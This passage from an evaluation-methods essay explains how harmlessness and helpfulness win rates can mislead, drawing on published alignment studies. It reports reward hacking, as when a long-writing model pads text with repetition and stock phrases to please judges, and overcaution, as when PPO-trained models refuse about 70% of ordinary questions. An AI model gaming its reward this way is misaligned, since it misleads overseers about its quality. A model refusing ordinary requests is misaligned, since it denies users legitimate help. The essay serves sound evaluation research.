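Suppose two models both give harmful answers to all 100 prompts in a risky test set, and the new model's answer is milder on 70 of them. Its harmlessness win rate is 70%, even though all its answers are harmful. Conversely, two models that never write anything harmful will tie on every prompt, so each has a win rate of only 50%.

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case close to the first example. Its system writes a response in short segments and tends to reject segments that get low scores from a reward model. With an early 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the system won or tied 97.5% of comparisons with the unaligned model on HH-RLHF prompts, averaged over two judges. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of requests that succeeded fell only from 100%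 to 93%. The prompts were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but someone who saw only the 97.5% would expect a far safer model.

Relative quality can even improve while absolute harm increases. Li and colleagues also tested TreeBoN, a rival method, on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. GPT-4's average score for the responses to HH-RLHF prompts rose from 7.05 to 7.58 out of 10, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded also rose, from 71% to 75% on AdvBench and from 85% to 90% on SafeRLHF.

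The choice of baseline can make this problem worse. Campbell and colleagues compared each corrected response with the harmful original, using the relevant type of harm as the criterion. A bare refusal should easily beat the original, and so might a response that is only somewhat less harmful. The researchers acknowledge that focusing on one type of harm may miss other factors, such as whether the response is relevant to the prompt.

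Rare severe failures have almost no effect on a win rate. Suppose a model wins 55% of 1,000 comparisons, but five of its reports recommend a lethal dose of a drug. Even if those errors turned five wins into losses, they lowered the win rate by only half a percentage point, while the margin of error is about three points. The evaluator has to count such failures separately and read each one. If n independent responses contain no severe failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 0.3% for 1,000 responses.

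A harmlessness win rate therefore needs at least three absolute measures beside it.

| Measure | Prompts to use | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses with harmful content, by severity | Hostile, sensitive and ordinary | The model beats the baseline but is still dangerous |
| Share of requests refused, fully or partly | Ordinary and sensitive | The model became more harmless by refusing legitimate requests |
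| Share of checked claims that are false | Ordinary and sensitive | The judge overlooked confident errors |

Partial refusals matter more in long responses than in short ones. A model writing a report might answer nine parts of a request and leave out the tenth without saying so, and a test with short factual questions wouldn't detect this. In the Preference Vectors study, GPT-4o scores refusals from 0 to 1, which can capture partial refusals. But an average of 10% could mean that the model fully refused one question in ten or half-refused one in five, so the evaluator should report full and partial refusals separately.

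Helpfulness and harmlessness win rates both need factual checks alongside them. A wrong drug dose makes a report less helpful and more harmful, and a judge who doesn't notice the error will miss both problems.

### Gains that only the judge can see

Training can also raise a win rate without improving the responses in people's judgement. A reward model's score partly reflects real quality and partly error. Training for high scores increases both, and may eventually increase mainly the error. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. A judge with similar errors will count the result as an improvement, as in the broken links example.

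A simple calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the quality of a model's responses and the error in their reward scores are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If a developer selects responses with high scores, on average half of the extra score is quality and half is error, so people see only half of the gain. If a second judge's errors are the same size and have a correlation of ρ with the first judge's, its score will rise by (1 + ρ)/2 of the gain, or 80% when ρ = 0.6. Real training can do worse, because it can push responses so far from the reward model's training data that quality falls while the score keeps rising.

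Liang and colleagues built preference vectors with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of DPO. They scored the results with reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that also supplied the training preferences.

| Model | Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Refusal of ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | DPO | 1.39 | 3.59 | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PPO | 1.89 | 5.48 | 70.7% |
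| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 69.8% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 1.34 | 2.47 | 26.3% |
| Mistral 7B | PPO | 0.32 | 3.11 | 82.5% |

PPO raised both the helpfulness and harmlessness scores of both Llama models, but the resulting models refused about 70% of ordinary questions. This may be partly because PKU-SafeRLHF contains many hostile prompts, on which a polite refusal can score well even for helpfulness. Although the two qualities were scored separately, the trade-off between them showed up only on ordinary prompts.

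A large gain on the training reward with a small gain elsewhere is another warning sign. In the Mistral tests by Li and colleagues, their method raised the average score from the reward model that guided generation from 5.05 to 12.49, while TreeBoN reached 9.46. GPT-4's scores are on a different scale and can't be compared directly with the rewards, but they were almost the same for the two methods, at 7.65 and 7.58 out of 10, despite the three-point gap in reward.

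Three checks can expose over-optimisation. Testing on new prompts shows whether the gain is limited to requests like those in training. Using a different judge shows whether the gain depends on one reward model's errors. Human comparison can reveal errors that the automatic judges share.

Wang and colleagues used the first two checks in their 2026 study of reward shaping, a way of adjusting rewards before they guide the model. They trained one version on questions from Reddit and tested it on HH-RLHF and on malicious questions from HarmfulQA, where it again earned more reward than the alternatives. The same reward model scored the responses, so this test couldn't reveal that model's errors. They also guided the writing with one reward model and scored it with another. Finally, they had GPT-4 compare responses to 300 prompts, and their method's average win-or-tie rates were 67% to 70% against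 three kinds of baseline. Together, the checks are fairly good evidence that the gain wasn't limited to one reward model. They don't show that people would agree. They also don't show whether harmlessness improved, because GPT-4 gave only a combined score.

GPT-4o and people can disagree about overcautious responses. In one example from the Preference Vectors study, someone asks how to make a former partner regret ending the relationship. The response calls this "unethical and illegal" and warns of criminal charges. GPT-4o rated it favourably, but people didn't. Liang and colleagues observe that GPT-4o tended to favour complete answers, while people cared more about whether the opening sentences addressed the question. An evaluator with a small budget for human judging could spend part of it on ordinary requests that sound slightly risky, because a model trained to score well with an automatic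 judge may become too cautious on those first.

### LongWriter-Zero's win rates, read closely

Wu and colleagues trained LongWriter-Zero, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, using separate rewards for suitable length, writing quality, and following the required format without repetition. They compared it with six leading models from 2025 on about 200 instructions from real users, and GPT-4.1 judged every pair in both orders. Its win rates ranged from just over 62% to 98.2%, which are among the more impressive published results for long writing.

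Even the lowest of these win rates, 62%, is unlikely to be due to chance, since with 200 prompts its 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 69%. GPT-4.1 is also a sound choice of judge. The reward for writing quality started from Qwen2.5-72B, which also judges Arena-Write, the researchers' other pairwise test, whereas GPT-4.1 comes from a different developer. The GPT-4.1 result is therefore better evidence against over-optimisation than the Arena-Write score. The researchers also left OpenAI's models out of the six baselines in case GPT-4.1 favoured them.

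Three human annotators with undergraduate degrees compared LongWriter-Zero with two of the six baselines, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. LongWriter-Zero's win rates were slightly lower with these annotators than with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but the annotators still preferred it to both models. This supports the direction of the automatic result for those two models. Only GPT-4.1 judged the other four comparisons, including those with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

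The size of the advantage is less certain. On WritingBench, a set of 1,200 writing tasks scored by a smaller model trained on human ratings, LongWriter-Zero received 8.69 out of 10 and Qwen3-235B received 8.68. Wu and colleagues suggest that a single scoring model may fail to separate strong systems, and the human preference for LongWriter-Zero over Qwen3-235B supports this. But GPT-4.1 may also have given credit for qualities that did not affect the WritingBench scores.

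Some of those qualities could be tricks learned in training. The researchers found that the model sometimes used stock openings such as "Early morning...", repeated passages in slightly different words to reach the required length, and inserted sophisticated terms that added nothing. Their countermeasures reduced these habits but did not eliminate them. GPT-4.1's instructions called for sufficient length, depth and detail, and explicitly permitted "properly justified repetition", so GPT-4.1 might have tolerated some of the same padding. The researchers did not publish a length-controlled win rate, which could have helped check for this.

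The instructions also called for a single verdict based on relevance and completeness, writing quality, creativity, specificity and tone. Neither factual accuracy nor harmlessness was a separate criterion. The researchers acknowledge that their training reward doesn't cover detailed factual accuracy either. A model could therefore score higher on specificity in both training and testing by inventing convincing examples. The researchers say in their ethics statement that an assessment found no added risk of harm, but their results include no harmlessness win rate, harm rate or refusal rate.

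The win rates also cover shorter documents. One of the paper's sample instructions asks for a 400-word ghost story, and the paper doesn't break down the results by requested length. The training prompts and test instructions both come from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the paper doesn't describe any search for test instructions that nearly copy training prompts.

GPT-4.1 and a few human readers preferred LongWriter-Zero's writing to that of two strong 2025 models on requests from real users. These preferences don't establish that the model's reports are more accurate or less harmful, or that its advantage holds at 5,000 words. Separate win rates for short and long requests, calculated from the existing verdicts, would address the question of length. To assess accuracy and harm, people would need to check a sample of the longest responses for false and dangerous statements.
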